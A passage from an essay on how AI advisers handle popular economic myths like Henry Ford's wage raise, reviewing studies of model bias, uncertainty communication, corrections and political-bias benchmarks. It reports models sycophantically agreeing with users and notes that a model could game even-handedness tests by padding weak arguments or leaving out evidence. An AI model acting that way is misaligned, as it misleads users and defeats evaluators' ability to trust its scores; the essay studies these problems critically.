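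Lee and colleagues then replaced the first study's result with a false one without telling the models. Each pair of studies had three false versions, and in almost half of the cases a model's prediction depended on which version it saw. Average accuracy was 64 percent for the commercial models and 50 percent for the others, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88 percent. Three economists answered ten of these questions and scored 23 percent, compared with 50 percent for the commercial models on the same questions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people also trust findings they are given.

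### How far results on science carry over

There is more evidence on how models treat users who doubt established science. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) found that three small downloadable models did not retreat into false balance when a user was sceptical about climate change, vaccines or evolution. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen2.5-7B used moderately more of this language but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed.

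Mistral's steadiness may have been accidental. Cheon trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user was sceptical. They were right every time with Llama and Qwen but only 72 percent of the time with Mistral, which suggests that Mistral's internal activity didn't clearly reflect the user's scepticism. After five increasingly sceptical messages, Mistral too began to assert the consensus more strongly.

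Llama was also less reliable than the first result suggests. Over the same five messages, it corrected climate myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. It also corrected vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Cheon's multi-turn test used few items, and its main measure counts phrases, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that one subject or one exchange is not enough to judge a model.

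*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations in which the user revealed a political identity through small talk. Five of the six gave every user essentially the same answer on climate change and Nazism. Grok was the exception, and it accommodated climate sceptics the most. The systems differed considerably on abortion. GPT agreed with each user, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but it didn't adopt those conservatives' view.

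The results on science probably carry over best to economic claims that nearly all experts reject, such as that cutting American income tax from today's rates would raise revenue. But developers have probably worked harder on vaccine and climate myths than on stories about tax cuts. Cheon's sceptics also knew that they were disputing a consensus, whereas a person who repeats the Ford story may not know that anyone disputes it.

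The effect of a minimum wage on jobs fits neither of Timoneda's categories. It is a factual question, unlike the morality of abortion, but experts disagree about it, unlike the cause of climate change. A model that treats it as settled will give an answer that is too certain. A model that treats it as a moral question may refuse to answer or tell each user what they already believe, even though it could give everyone the same account of the evidence.

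### Why models answer this way

Some of the lean comes from the text models learn from. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. The gap in favour of intervention was about 10 points before tuning and rose to 16 in one model and 20 in the other. But tuning also made both models more accurate overall. An untuned model may make more random errors, which would hide a lean it already had, so the comparison doesn't prove that tuning added to the lean.

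Tuning can also help. In the *EconCausal* tests, tuned versions of the same two models were on average 20 points more accurate than the untuned versions when the supplied finding was false.

Later training probably explains much of the sycophancy. As Timoneda describes it, developers have people rank a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind that rank highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. The same stage can teach caution, because developers write rules about when a model should stay neutral and raters apply them. This may be why the models in Gürdal and Torul's study avoided "strongly agree". But some models are more cautious than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" to a third of the statements and Grok 4.1 to almost none. Their developers presumably train on much the same public text, so the difference more likely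 reflects the developers' own choices.

Diogo Costa is president of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American organisation that promotes free markets. In the foundation's *AI's Salience Bias* (2026), he describes asking ChatGPT about opposition to data centres. ChatGPT replied that American data centres had directly used about 65 billion litres of water in 2023. When Costa objected that the number meant little without context, ChatGPT added that this was less than 0.07 percent of what American farms use for irrigation, and attributed its first answer to news coverage that leaves out such comparisons.

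The comparison is useful, but a national average doesn't show whether a town with a dry reservoir can supply a data centre. The episode is weak evidence of bias in the training text, because a model that had learned to please its user would also have produced a friendlier figure after a complaint, and a model's account of its own mistake doesn't reliably explain the cause.

Costa concludes that FEE should improve the material that shapes models' default answers. He wants it to produce durable work that is easy to retrieve, and to care about how economic ideas appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in teaching materials. He says the aim is to teach models to raise the questions good economists ask, such as "Compared with what?" and who bears the cost, and not to trick ChatGPT into repeating FEE's opinions.

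Those are good questions to ask of any folk economic narrative, and FEE is open about what it is doing. Costa gives no evidence that such writing changes a model's answers, but that is plausible because models learn from public text. A trade union or a tenants' group could do the same with different comparisons. If many groups do, models may learn the framing of whichever side publishes most, and publishing volume is no better a guide to the truth than a story's popularity.

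## How to word the answer

Whatever text a model has learned from, the wording of its answer affects what the user comes away believing. Suppose a user asks, "Is it true that Henry Ford doubled wages so that his workers could buy his cars?" An AI adviser can answer this question, and most others about folk economic narratives, in six steps:

1. Find the component claim that the user relies on. Here it is the motive, since the question turns on "so that".
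2. Answer that claim first. "Probably not as the main reason" takes six words.
3. Give the claim's standing and the kind of evidence behind it. The evidence for a motive is what people said and did at the time, while simple arithmetic can test whether car sales paid for the raise.
4. Name who disagrees and about what. Historians and economists dispute why Ford raised pay, but they agree that he did.
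5. Keep any policy question separate. If the user brings up the minimum wage, the adviser should answer with evidence about minimum wages.
6. Say what would change the assessment, such as a company letter from 1913 about selling cars to the workforce.

People sometimes rely on a claim they haven't stated. A student writing about Detroit in 1914 may need only Ford's motive for raising wages. A café owner who says "I'm raising wages because it worked for Ford" is relying on a general rule that companies get the money back. The adviser should address that rule first, because the owner could lose money. If the user's purpose isn't clear, the adviser can answer the claim as stated and add a clause about the next most likely one, which is usually quicker than asking.

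Most answers shouldn't include all six steps. A user who asks what year Ford doubled wages needs only "1914". But if the user asks "What year did Ford double wages so that his workers could buy his cars?", the adviser should add that selling cars probably wasn't the main reason, to avoid accepting a loaded premise. It can skip the step on disagreement if no qualified person disagrees, and the step on policy if the user hasn't raised a policy question. It doesn't need to say what would change its assessment when arithmetic has settled the matter. It should include more of the steps when the user is about to spend money or publish something.

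### Four replies about Ford

An adviser could simply accept the story:

> Yes. In 1914 Ford doubled his workers' pay to five dollars a day because he understood that well-paid workers could afford his cars. They became loyal customers, and the extra sales soon paid for the raise. Companies today could learn from him.

The date and the amount are right, which makes the rest sound reliable. But the reply states a doubtful motive as fact and adds a false mechanism that the user hadn't mentioned. It also ends with a lesson the user didn't ask for.

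Another adviser might debunk the story too strongly:

> No, that's a myth. Ford raised pay because workers kept quitting. Turnover fell from 370 percent in 1913 to 16 percent in 1915, so the raise paid for itself. He never expected his workers to buy his cars.

The turnover figures are real, but most of the fall in turnover came before the raise, and savings on training covered only a small part of the raise's cost. Nobody can know that Ford "never" had customers in mind. Raff and Summers, who traced the raise to the company's labour problems, called the motives "difficult to pin down" and noted that Ford's ghostwriters were inconsistent about them. If an adviser says "never" and the user later finds Ford's own remarks about workers as customers, the user will have reason to distrust the adviser on other subjects.

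A cautious adviser might produce a falsely balanced reply:

> Historians and economists have long debated why Ford raised wages. Some believe he wanted his workers to be able to buy his cars, while others point to high staff turnover. Both explanations are probably partly right.

It is hard to find a factual error in this reply, but it gives the user no evidence and doesn't even confirm that the raise happened. "Somewhere in between" is also nearly meaningless, because there is no midpoint between wanting to sell cars and wanting to keep workers.

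The last reply sorts the claims:

> Ford probably didn't raise wages mainly so that his workers could buy his cars. He roughly doubled the minimum pay at his factory in 1914, to five dollars a day, though part of that was a bonus with conditions. When he announced the raise, he talked about sharing the company's success and didn't mention workers as customers. He made that argument later, in the 1920s. Historians still disagree about how much he wanted steadier workers, harder work or good publicity. The workers' purchases couldn't have paid for the raise, because each man would have had to buy nearly five cars a year. The popular story would be more likely if someone found a company letter from 1913 about selling cars to the workforce.

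The reply answers the user's question in the first six words and then confirms the part of the story that is true. The user can look up the dated statements it gives as evidence about the motive, and can check the reasoning about car purchases with a calculator. It leaves out the minimum wage because the user didn't mention it. The sentence about historians is the weakest because nobody has polled them.

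A user on a phone may prefer a shorter version: "That probably wasn't Ford's main reason. He did roughly double pay in 1914, but he didn't argue that workers should be customers until the 1920s." This version leaves out the mechanism and the historians' disagreement but is still accurate.

### How uncertain a claim is

Scientists and journalists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a vague statement that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

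| What readers saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four such experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. In the experiment on migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. The researchers also tested this on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment. Adding a range to the rate caused no measurable loss of trust.

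In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a statistic about COVID-19 on 10,519 people in 12 countries and found a similar but weaker pattern. Giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement made people trust the source less. They advise communicators who have a range not to replace it with a general remark about uncertainty.

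Lower trust isn't always bad, because people should rely less on an uncertain number. But the unemployment range stayed within 5 percent of the estimate, and readers of the vague statement couldn't know that. Readers who are given a range, however, may notice it without judging how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, the change made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

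An adviser should give the range and say what it implies. For California's fast-food minimum wage, it could write, "Estimates range from a 3 percent fall in jobs to a 3 percent rise, so we don't yet know whether employment rose or fell." It shouldn't rely on the word "estimated" to convey doubt, because adding it to a figure did not make readers see the figure as more uncertain.

Because a motive has no numerical range, the closest equivalent is to say which explanations remain plausible and which the evidence counts against, as the sorting reply does. These experiments didn't test that approach.

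### How good the evidence is

A precise estimate can come from a poor study. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed Americans a graphic about how much eye protection reduces the risk of catching COVID-19. In the second of two trials, 1,191 people saw it with the evidence labelled "high" quality, labelled "low" quality, or not labelled. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.07 with the "low" label and 4.48 with no label. The difference between "high" and no label wasn't statistically significant, so people responded to unlabelled evidence much as if it were high quality.

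Readers may have assumed that the evidence was good, or that it was average and reacted more strongly to bad news about it than to good. Either way, an adviser that repeats a weak study's result without comment will probably make it look stronger than it is, so weak evidence needs a label more than strong evidence does. For Ford's motive, one sentence is enough: "The evidence is mostly what he told reporters, which is a weak guide to what he was thinking."

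Such labels can make public health campaigns less effective. In the first trial, people who saw the "low" label were less inclined to wear eye protection than those who saw "high", though the second trial found no significant difference. An adviser answering a question about economic history has much less reason to hide a weakness in the evidence, because it isn't running a campaign.

### What economists agree on

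Telling people what economists think changes fewer minds than one might expect. Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans how economists' opinions split on five policy issues and found small to moderate changes in their views. Those views changed more when the consensus was attributed to a general sample of people than when it was attributed to economists. They also changed less on symbolic issues than on technical ones. On symbolic issues, people used their trust or distrust of economists to defend what they already believed.

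*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 204 Americans. Participants rated a statement from 1 to 5, saw how 100 economists or 100 members of the public had supposedly answered, and rated it again. On trade with China, they moved 0.17 points towards the answers they saw when these came from economists and 0.11 when they came from the public. On the gold standard, they moved 0.31 and 0.13 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The economists had the larger effect both times, which might suggest that the sample was too small to detect a difference, but a later study with five issues found no advantage for economists either.

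The result changed when participants first had to explain, step by step, how trade with China affects the American economy. They then moved more towards the economists than towards the public, probably because trying to explain it had shown them how little they knew. The effect appeared even when they explained something unrelated to the issue.

In a paid experiment, economists did have more influence than ordinary people, though not much. For *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) asked 3,000 Americans in November 2020 to predict whether unemployment and inflation would go up or down, with a chance to win $10 for a correct answer. If at least 90 percent of professional economists predicted the opposite, only 24 percent of participants would change their answer on unemployment and 34 percent on inflation. Between 14 and 16 percent would change it to match other participants of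 about their own age. Economists may have had more influence here because participants could win money for being right, while those in the other experiments were giving opinions on policy.

An adviser should still report expert agreement, because users may otherwise misjudge it, but it should add a reason that would make sense to someone who distrusts economists. It should also say exactly which question the experts answered. Sapienza and Zingales warn that publicising economists' answer to a narrow question leaves room for "a great deal of manipulation" when the public takes it as an answer to a broader one.

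### Correcting a belief

People often keep using an explanation after learning it is false, especially if they hear no other. In an experiment Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but fewer did so if they also read about signs of arson. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found in 2015 that a false explanation for a fictional politician's resignation was corrected better by giving another explanation than by a denial.

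If an adviser says only that Ford didn't raise pay to sell cars, users may keep believing the old story because they have nothing to replace it with. The adviser should add that the company wanted a steady workforce and had the profits to pay for one. It has to judge the evidence for this explanation as carefully as the evidence for the old one, because users may hold on to the replacement just as firmly. Whether the myth or the fact comes first probably matters less. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared several formats in 2021 and found that the order made little difference.

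*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites earlier research finding that corrections rarely backfire and that adding an explanation can make them work better. In its two studies of AI corrections, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated the headline again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search. They opened with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and gave reasons and sources in under 300 words. One chatbot had left-leaning instructions and news sources, and the other had right-leaning ones.

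| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. The chatbots helped on the whole because they were right 80 to 91 percent of the time. But He and colleagues note that a general-purpose model may make more mistakes than one set up for fact-checking. Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference.

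Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the studies don't show how long the effect lasts. Headlines are simpler than popular stories about the economy, which usually contain both true and false claims. If a verdict on a story works like a verdict on a headline, calling the whole Ford story "false" would make people less likely to believe that the raise happened, though it did. The adviser should open by naming the claim that the user relies on and giving a verdict on it.

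### How readers judge an AI's answer

Users usually can't see how confident a model is, so they infer it from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this misleads them. The researchers took answers to exam and trivia questions from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) and recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

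Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and opened them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

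This directly supports calibrated wording, but such wording works only if the model's confidence is informative. On the economic statements that most divide experts, some models' confidence barely indicates whether their answers match the panel's. In those cases, an adviser should base its wording on the evidence and the experts' disagreement.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes findings that users trust AI answers more when the answers contain references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. An adviser should therefore cite a source only if it supports the particular claim.

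Villavicencio and colleagues also tested a method close to grading each claim. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Shading made them agree with the AI more often. No version reliably improved their accuracy.

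A diagram showed the scores for each step as percentages, so sentences such as "this part is doubtful" may have a different effect. Still, users could take careful grading as a sign that the adviser has already done the checking. Giving them something quick to check, such as the date of a quotation or a short sum, might reduce that risk.

Only some of the recommendations for wording have support from experiments with AI answers, and none of those experiments used a folk economic narrative.

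| Recommendation | Tested with AI answers? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Match the wording to the confidence | Yes | Exam and trivia questions |
| Avoid unnecessary length | Yes | Exam and trivia questions |
| Open with a verdict | Partly | Headline checks, which all opened with one |
| Grade each claim separately | Partly | Medical answers, where scores for each step reduced checking |
| Give a range instead of a vague warning | No | Carried over from news and health statistics |
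| Say when evidence is weak | No | Carried over from a health graphic |
| Give a reason along with expert agreement | No | Surveys in which agreement alone had limited effect |
| Replace a false explanation with a better one | No | Carried over from stories about a fire and a resignation |
| Separate the policy question | No | Argument only |
| Say what would change the assessment | No | Argument only |

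### Homework, a speech and an argument

Suppose a ten-year-old asks for two sentences about why Henry Ford raised wages. The adviser could write, "In 1914 Henry Ford raised his workers' pay to five dollars a day, about twice as much as before. Historians think he mainly wanted workers who would stay and work hard, and years later he said that well-paid workers could buy his cars." This leaves out the bonus conditions and most of the dispute, but it separates what happened from why, and the word "think" shows that the reason is less certain than the raise. If the child needs the popular answer for a worksheet, the last clause lets them mention it without writing anything false.

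A campaigner for higher wages may ask for a speech that uses the story. A speech argues for one side, so the adviser doesn't need to grade claims in the middle of it, but it shouldn't write false ones. An accurate passage can still be persuasive:

> In 1914 Henry Ford doubled the pay of thousands of his workers. His company's profits rose that year and the next. Ford came to believe that a company's own workers should be its best customers.

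Every sentence in the speech is true, but listeners may conclude that the raise caused the profits, although the assembly line was spreading through the factory at the same time. The adviser can tell the campaigner this in a note below the speech, and warn that an opponent may reply that Ford raised pay voluntarily and disliked wage laws. If a business group asks for a speech that presents the raise as proof that companies don't need a minimum wage, the adviser should help just as willingly and include an equally frank note.

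Some users reject the correction. One might answer, "Ford said it himself. You're just repeating what anti-union economists say." The adviser should first agree with the part that is right:

> You're right that Ford said it. The clearest version I know of is from 1926, twelve years after the raise, and he gave other reasons in 1914. If you've seen an earlier quotation, it would help your case.

Whether the adviser should then change its assessment depends on what the user offers. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

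odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that selling cars to workers was the main motive, or odds of 1 to 9. If a letter from 1913 were 18 times as likely to exist under that motive as under the others, the odds would rise to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. A user is about as likely to repeat the claim more angrily whether it is true or false, so the repetition should not change the odds, and an adviser that gives in to it is being sycophantic.

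If a user objects, an AI adviser should avoid repeating the same verdict more forcefully. It can try once more with a different piece of evidence, then acknowledge the disagreement and move on to whatever else the user wants. The headline studies let participants ask as many questions as they liked, but they don't show which reply works best with someone who objects.

### Too long, evasive or preachy

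People who ask a yes-or-no question often don't want a reply of more than 100 words. A long reply can waste their time and make the answer seem more reliable than it is. *U-Lens* (2026) adds that hedges in a long response leave users to work out which uncertain parts matter for their task. Advisers can avoid both problems by grading only the claims that the user relies on and putting any doubt right beside them. For most questions about Ford, that takes two or three sentences.

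Graded answers can sound evasive when they hedge every sentence equally. "The raise happened, the motive is doubtful and the mechanism is false" is more definite than "it's complicated". Calling a story "unverifiable" isn't a safe alternative, since that verdict lowered trust in true headlines in one of the two studies and raised it slightly in the other. When the user asks a yes-or-no question, the reply should begin with "yes", "no", "mostly" or "probably not".

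The complaint about lecturing is harder to answer with experiments, because the studies mainly measured trust, agreement and confidence. An adviser could follow Meyers and colleagues and ask users to explain how the money would have returned to Ford. This could make some of them more open to expert opinion, but a person who wanted an answer may resent a quiz. The adviser can instead do the sum itself and let the user check it. It should also leave out guesses about why the user believed the story, and any moral the user didn't ask for.

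Before making an unprompted correction, the adviser should consider whether it could change what the user does or says next. If someone mentions the Ford story in passing while asking for help with a spreadsheet, the adviser should just help with the spreadsheet, unless the spreadsheet assumes that the company will recover the money from a pay rise through sales to its staff.

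## How to test the answers

A developer can give a model good rules for answering and still not know whether its answers leave people better informed. Four published tests score how models handle political questions. Anthropic and OpenAI each built one, researchers mostly at the Center for AI Safety built another, and Forum AI, a company specialising in expert-led evaluation, built the fourth. None of them includes questions about folk economic narratives, and each can give a good score to an answer that would mislead someone about such a narrative.

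### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics in American politics. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chose between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half. Separate scores recorded refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views.

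Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 percent, GPT-5 on 89 percent and Llama 4 on 66 percent. Anthropic was still reporting political even-handedness in its model documentation in June 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the pairs that both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

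κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two graders κ was 0.55, which implies that they would have agreed about 82 percent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was 10 percentage points higher, out of a possible 18.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where GPT-5 and Claude differed as graders. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got noticeably better arguments and evidence. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. So whether "economists disagree about this" passes as a helpful answer can depend on which model grades it.

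A bigger problem for economic claims is that the evidence may be unequal. Under the grading rules for arguments, graders compare the evidence in the two answers, including statistics and expert testimony. Suppose one question in a pair is what research supports the view that cutting income tax from today's rates raises revenue, and the other is what research supports the view that it loses revenue. An accurate adviser has much more to report for the second view, so a grader who follows the rules may well mark that answer "better" and fail the pair. The adviser could pass by padding the weak case or by leaving evidence out of the strong one.

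If one pair in ten were like this, a perfectly accurate adviser could score only 90 percent, and one that made every pair look equal could score 100. Nobody has counted how many of the 1,350 pairs are like this, but the share is probably small, because many prompts ask for the best case for a policy, and most policies have one. The rules also mention accuracy for explanations and analysis. Still, the leading models are only a few points apart, so a handful of such pairs could change their order.

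The test also can't detect an error that a model makes on both sides, such as accepting the popular stories about both Ford and Reagan.

### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. About 13 percent of the questions concerned the economy and work, according to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*.

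GPT-5 thinking graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and scores about 30 percent lower for the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions produced the most bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics.

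One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". This rule protects accurate answers that treat the sides unequally better than Anthropic's comparison does, because an adviser needn't build a case for a claim that almost no expert accepts. But the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and a yes-or-no decision treats a view that deserves a weight of 0.1 the same as one that deserves 0.5.

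OpenAI's list also has no entry for false balance. An answer that gives both sides of the tax-cut question equal weight could get a perfect score, because it dismisses nobody, amplifies nothing, expresses no opinion, covers both sides and doesn't refuse. OpenAI left web search out of the test, although an adviser would need it to answer a question about last month's minimum-wage study.

The method of asking the same question from five political positions is still worth copying, because it shows whether a trade unionist and a shop owner get the same facts. Anthropic's pairs of opposing requests don't directly measure this.

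### Scoring framing and helpfulness separately

A model can look even-handed by being equally evasive with everyone, so Phan, Kim and colleagues used two scores in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They asked models to praise and criticise 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, including regulation and deregulation, labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce, and the economists John Maynard Keynes and Milton Friedman. They worded the requests in several ways, which made 1,000 paired requests per model.

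An AI judge measured "sentiment consistency" by comparing the two answers in a pair for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words and selective scepticism. For "helpfulness consistency", a judge scored each answer separately on how fully it did what the user asked. A model that hedges everything scores well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, while one that writes whatever propaganda the prompt invites does the reverse.

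One score isn't enough, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest sentiment consistency of any commercial model tested, 48.6 percent, and the lowest helpfulness, 24.4 percent. Phan and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent and the average of the two hardly changed.

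False balance is one of the 38 techniques, but the judge scores how far two answers differ, so it may miss false balance that appears in both. Another technique on the list is "asymmetric skepticism", so an adviser might lose points for doubting the claim about tax revenue more than a well-supported claim from the left, even if the evidence justifies the difference.

The same problem affects the training method that Phan and colleagues built on these scores. They generated a left-slanted and a right-slanted answer on each topic and gave a model the highest reward for framing midway between them. This raised a small Qwen model's sentiment consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1. The midpoint is a sensible target for a portrait of a politician, but the truth about whether a tax cut paid for itself may lie close to one end. Phan and colleagues say that the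 method doesn't change consensus positions, but their main experiments don't measure factual accuracy.

### NewsBench and disputed claims

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what an adviser on economic stories needs, because it scores facts and neutrality separately. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write the standards. Specialists then applied them to sample answers, and the team tuned AI judges to match the specialists. The test has 3,135 prompts, nearly half of them from places such as Reddit.

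To assess neutrality, the judge first classifies the user's question. If the question is loaded, the answer should correct the premise "without overcorrection". An adviser that replied to the Ford question with "He never expected his workers to buy his cars" ought to fail for overcorrecting. But Forum AI keeps the full decision procedure secret, so outsiders can't check how the judge would treat such a reply.

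To test factuality, a model extracts every checkable claim from an answer, and the judge marks each one true or false. Experts had agreed to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and they marked all other claims "true", including those in legitimate dispute.

This rule stops a model from losing points for taking a defensible position, but it also hides false certainty. Consider three statements:

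- A $15 minimum wage reduces employment.
- A $15 minimum wage doesn't reduce employment.
- Economists disagree about whether a $15 minimum wage reduces employment.

Under the rule, all three can count as true, although two of them contradict each other. A model could get a perfect factual score while presenting one side of every open dispute as settled. The neutrality judge might catch some of these answers, but it checks for partisan slant, and many overconfident claims have none. "Ford raised pay because workers kept quitting" favours neither party, so it could pass both checks and still leave the user far too sure of Ford's motive.

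The experts also found the factual rule hard to apply. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.72 for neutrality and only 0.39 for factuality. In the factuality test set, about 20 percent of claims were false. If raters used "false" about that often, two of them would disagree on 32 percent of claims by chance, and an alpha of 0.39 would mean they actually disagreed on about one claim in five.

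Experts agree more about neutrality than about facts, which seems odd. Wilde and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about facts to how strictly raters applied the standard. Their example is a claim about what "most states" openly say. One rater may demand a count, while another accepts a general impression. "Most economists think minimum wages cost jobs" would cause the same problem. Raters can't show this difference with a yes-or-no label, so a third label for disputed claims, or a scale, would probably help. Raters might then disagree about whether some claims are "disputed" or "false".

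Another drawback of NewsBench's headline factual score for economic stories is that an answer passes only if it contains no false claims. If each claim independently has a 3 percent chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims passes 86 percent of the time and one with 15 claims passes 63 percent of the time. An adviser that separates a story into its parts makes more checkable claims, so it is more likely to fail than one that gives a vague answer. Wilde and colleagues also report the share of claims that are false, which avoids this problem.

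### One model, several verdicts

Phan and colleagues ran newer models on Anthropic's prompts as well as their own, and four of those models also took NewsBench.

| Model | Even-handed on Anthropic's prompts | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Neutral on NewsBench | No false claims on NewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | 83.0% | 75.4% |
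| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 score almost the same on Anthropic's prompts, but GPT-5.5 scores much higher than Claude on facts and lower on neutrality. A developer could make almost any of these models look good by publishing only the model's best score.

Newer tests have the same limits. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90 percent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides 57 percent of the time. This method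 counts whether both sides appear but ignores how much weight each deserves, so falsely balanced answers score well. The word limit also leaves little room to mention an opposing claim and add that hardly any economist accepts it.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which researchers compared about 148,000 texts from six models, covering 107 Swedish political issues, with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle, while Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender. This is useful evidence about partisanship, but a model can end up in the middle by repeating a mistaken assumption that every party shares.

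### A proposed test

The design below for testing answers about popular economic stories is a proposal that nobody has run. It combines the five slants from OpenAI, the separate helpfulness score from Phan and colleagues, and the expert grading from NewsBench.

The organisers would collect perhaps 40 stories, half appealing mainly to the left and half mainly to the right, with strong and weak claims in both halves. They would split each story into separate claims and word each claim precisely enough for experts to judge.

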